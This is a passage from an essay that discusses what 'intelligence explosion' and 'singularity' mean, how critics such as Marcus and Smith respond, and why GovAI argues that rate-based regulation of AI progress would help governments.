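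Critics can make the same mistake in reverse. Marcus points out that companies which boasted of replacing staff with AI have quietly started hiring again. This is a fair answer to anyone who says that machines can already do everything. But Good never said that, and the rehiring doesn't refute him because it doesn't bear on whether AI could speed up AI research.

However, words often have several senses without causing much harm. In the twentieth century, people used "population explosion" to describe something real without expecting an infinite number of people. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the direction AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. Someone can accept that AI is taking over more of the work of building AI but doubt that this will transform the world within a few years. A loose term lets such a person talk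 about the direction.

The loose sense is also more useful to governments. GovAI wants companies to report the pace of AI progress and suggests that governments consider a speed limit on the growth of capabilities. Officials could enforce such a limit long before any machine met Good's definition, but only if the rules measured a rate of progress. Rules that applied only once an ultraintelligent machine existed would take effect too late to be useful.

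This defence works better for "intelligence explosion" than for "singularity". Even in GovAI's loose sense, an explosion involves a quantity and at least a rough rate, so people can argue about whether it is happening. Altman and Musk give neither for the singularity. The loose sense of "explosion" does little harm if writers add a number, such as ten times the present pace for a year, and don't switch to a stronger sense mid-argument.

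In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that the prospect deserves so much attention. He complains that nearly every discussion of AI safety he hears is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent it. In September he had argued that AI is already superhuman in many respects and will probably soon be far superhuman in most or all. He wrote that the AI of 2040 would "look godlike" whether or not an intelligence explosion happened in 2027.

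He had given part of his reasoning in July, when he said that much of AI's value may come from running many copies and handling huge amounts of data, not from being far cleverer than a person. For example, a company that refines rare earth metals could record everything its workers do, and AI could suggest thousands of small improvements to the process. Such gains would change the economy without an intelligence explosion.

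Smith is right that many consequences don't depend on the label. A translator who loses her job to a machine is no better off if the machine improved at a steady exponential rate. But in the thirteen years between 2027 and 2040, a government can pass a law, see it fail and replace it. If the same change came within one year, there would be no time to replace a failed law.
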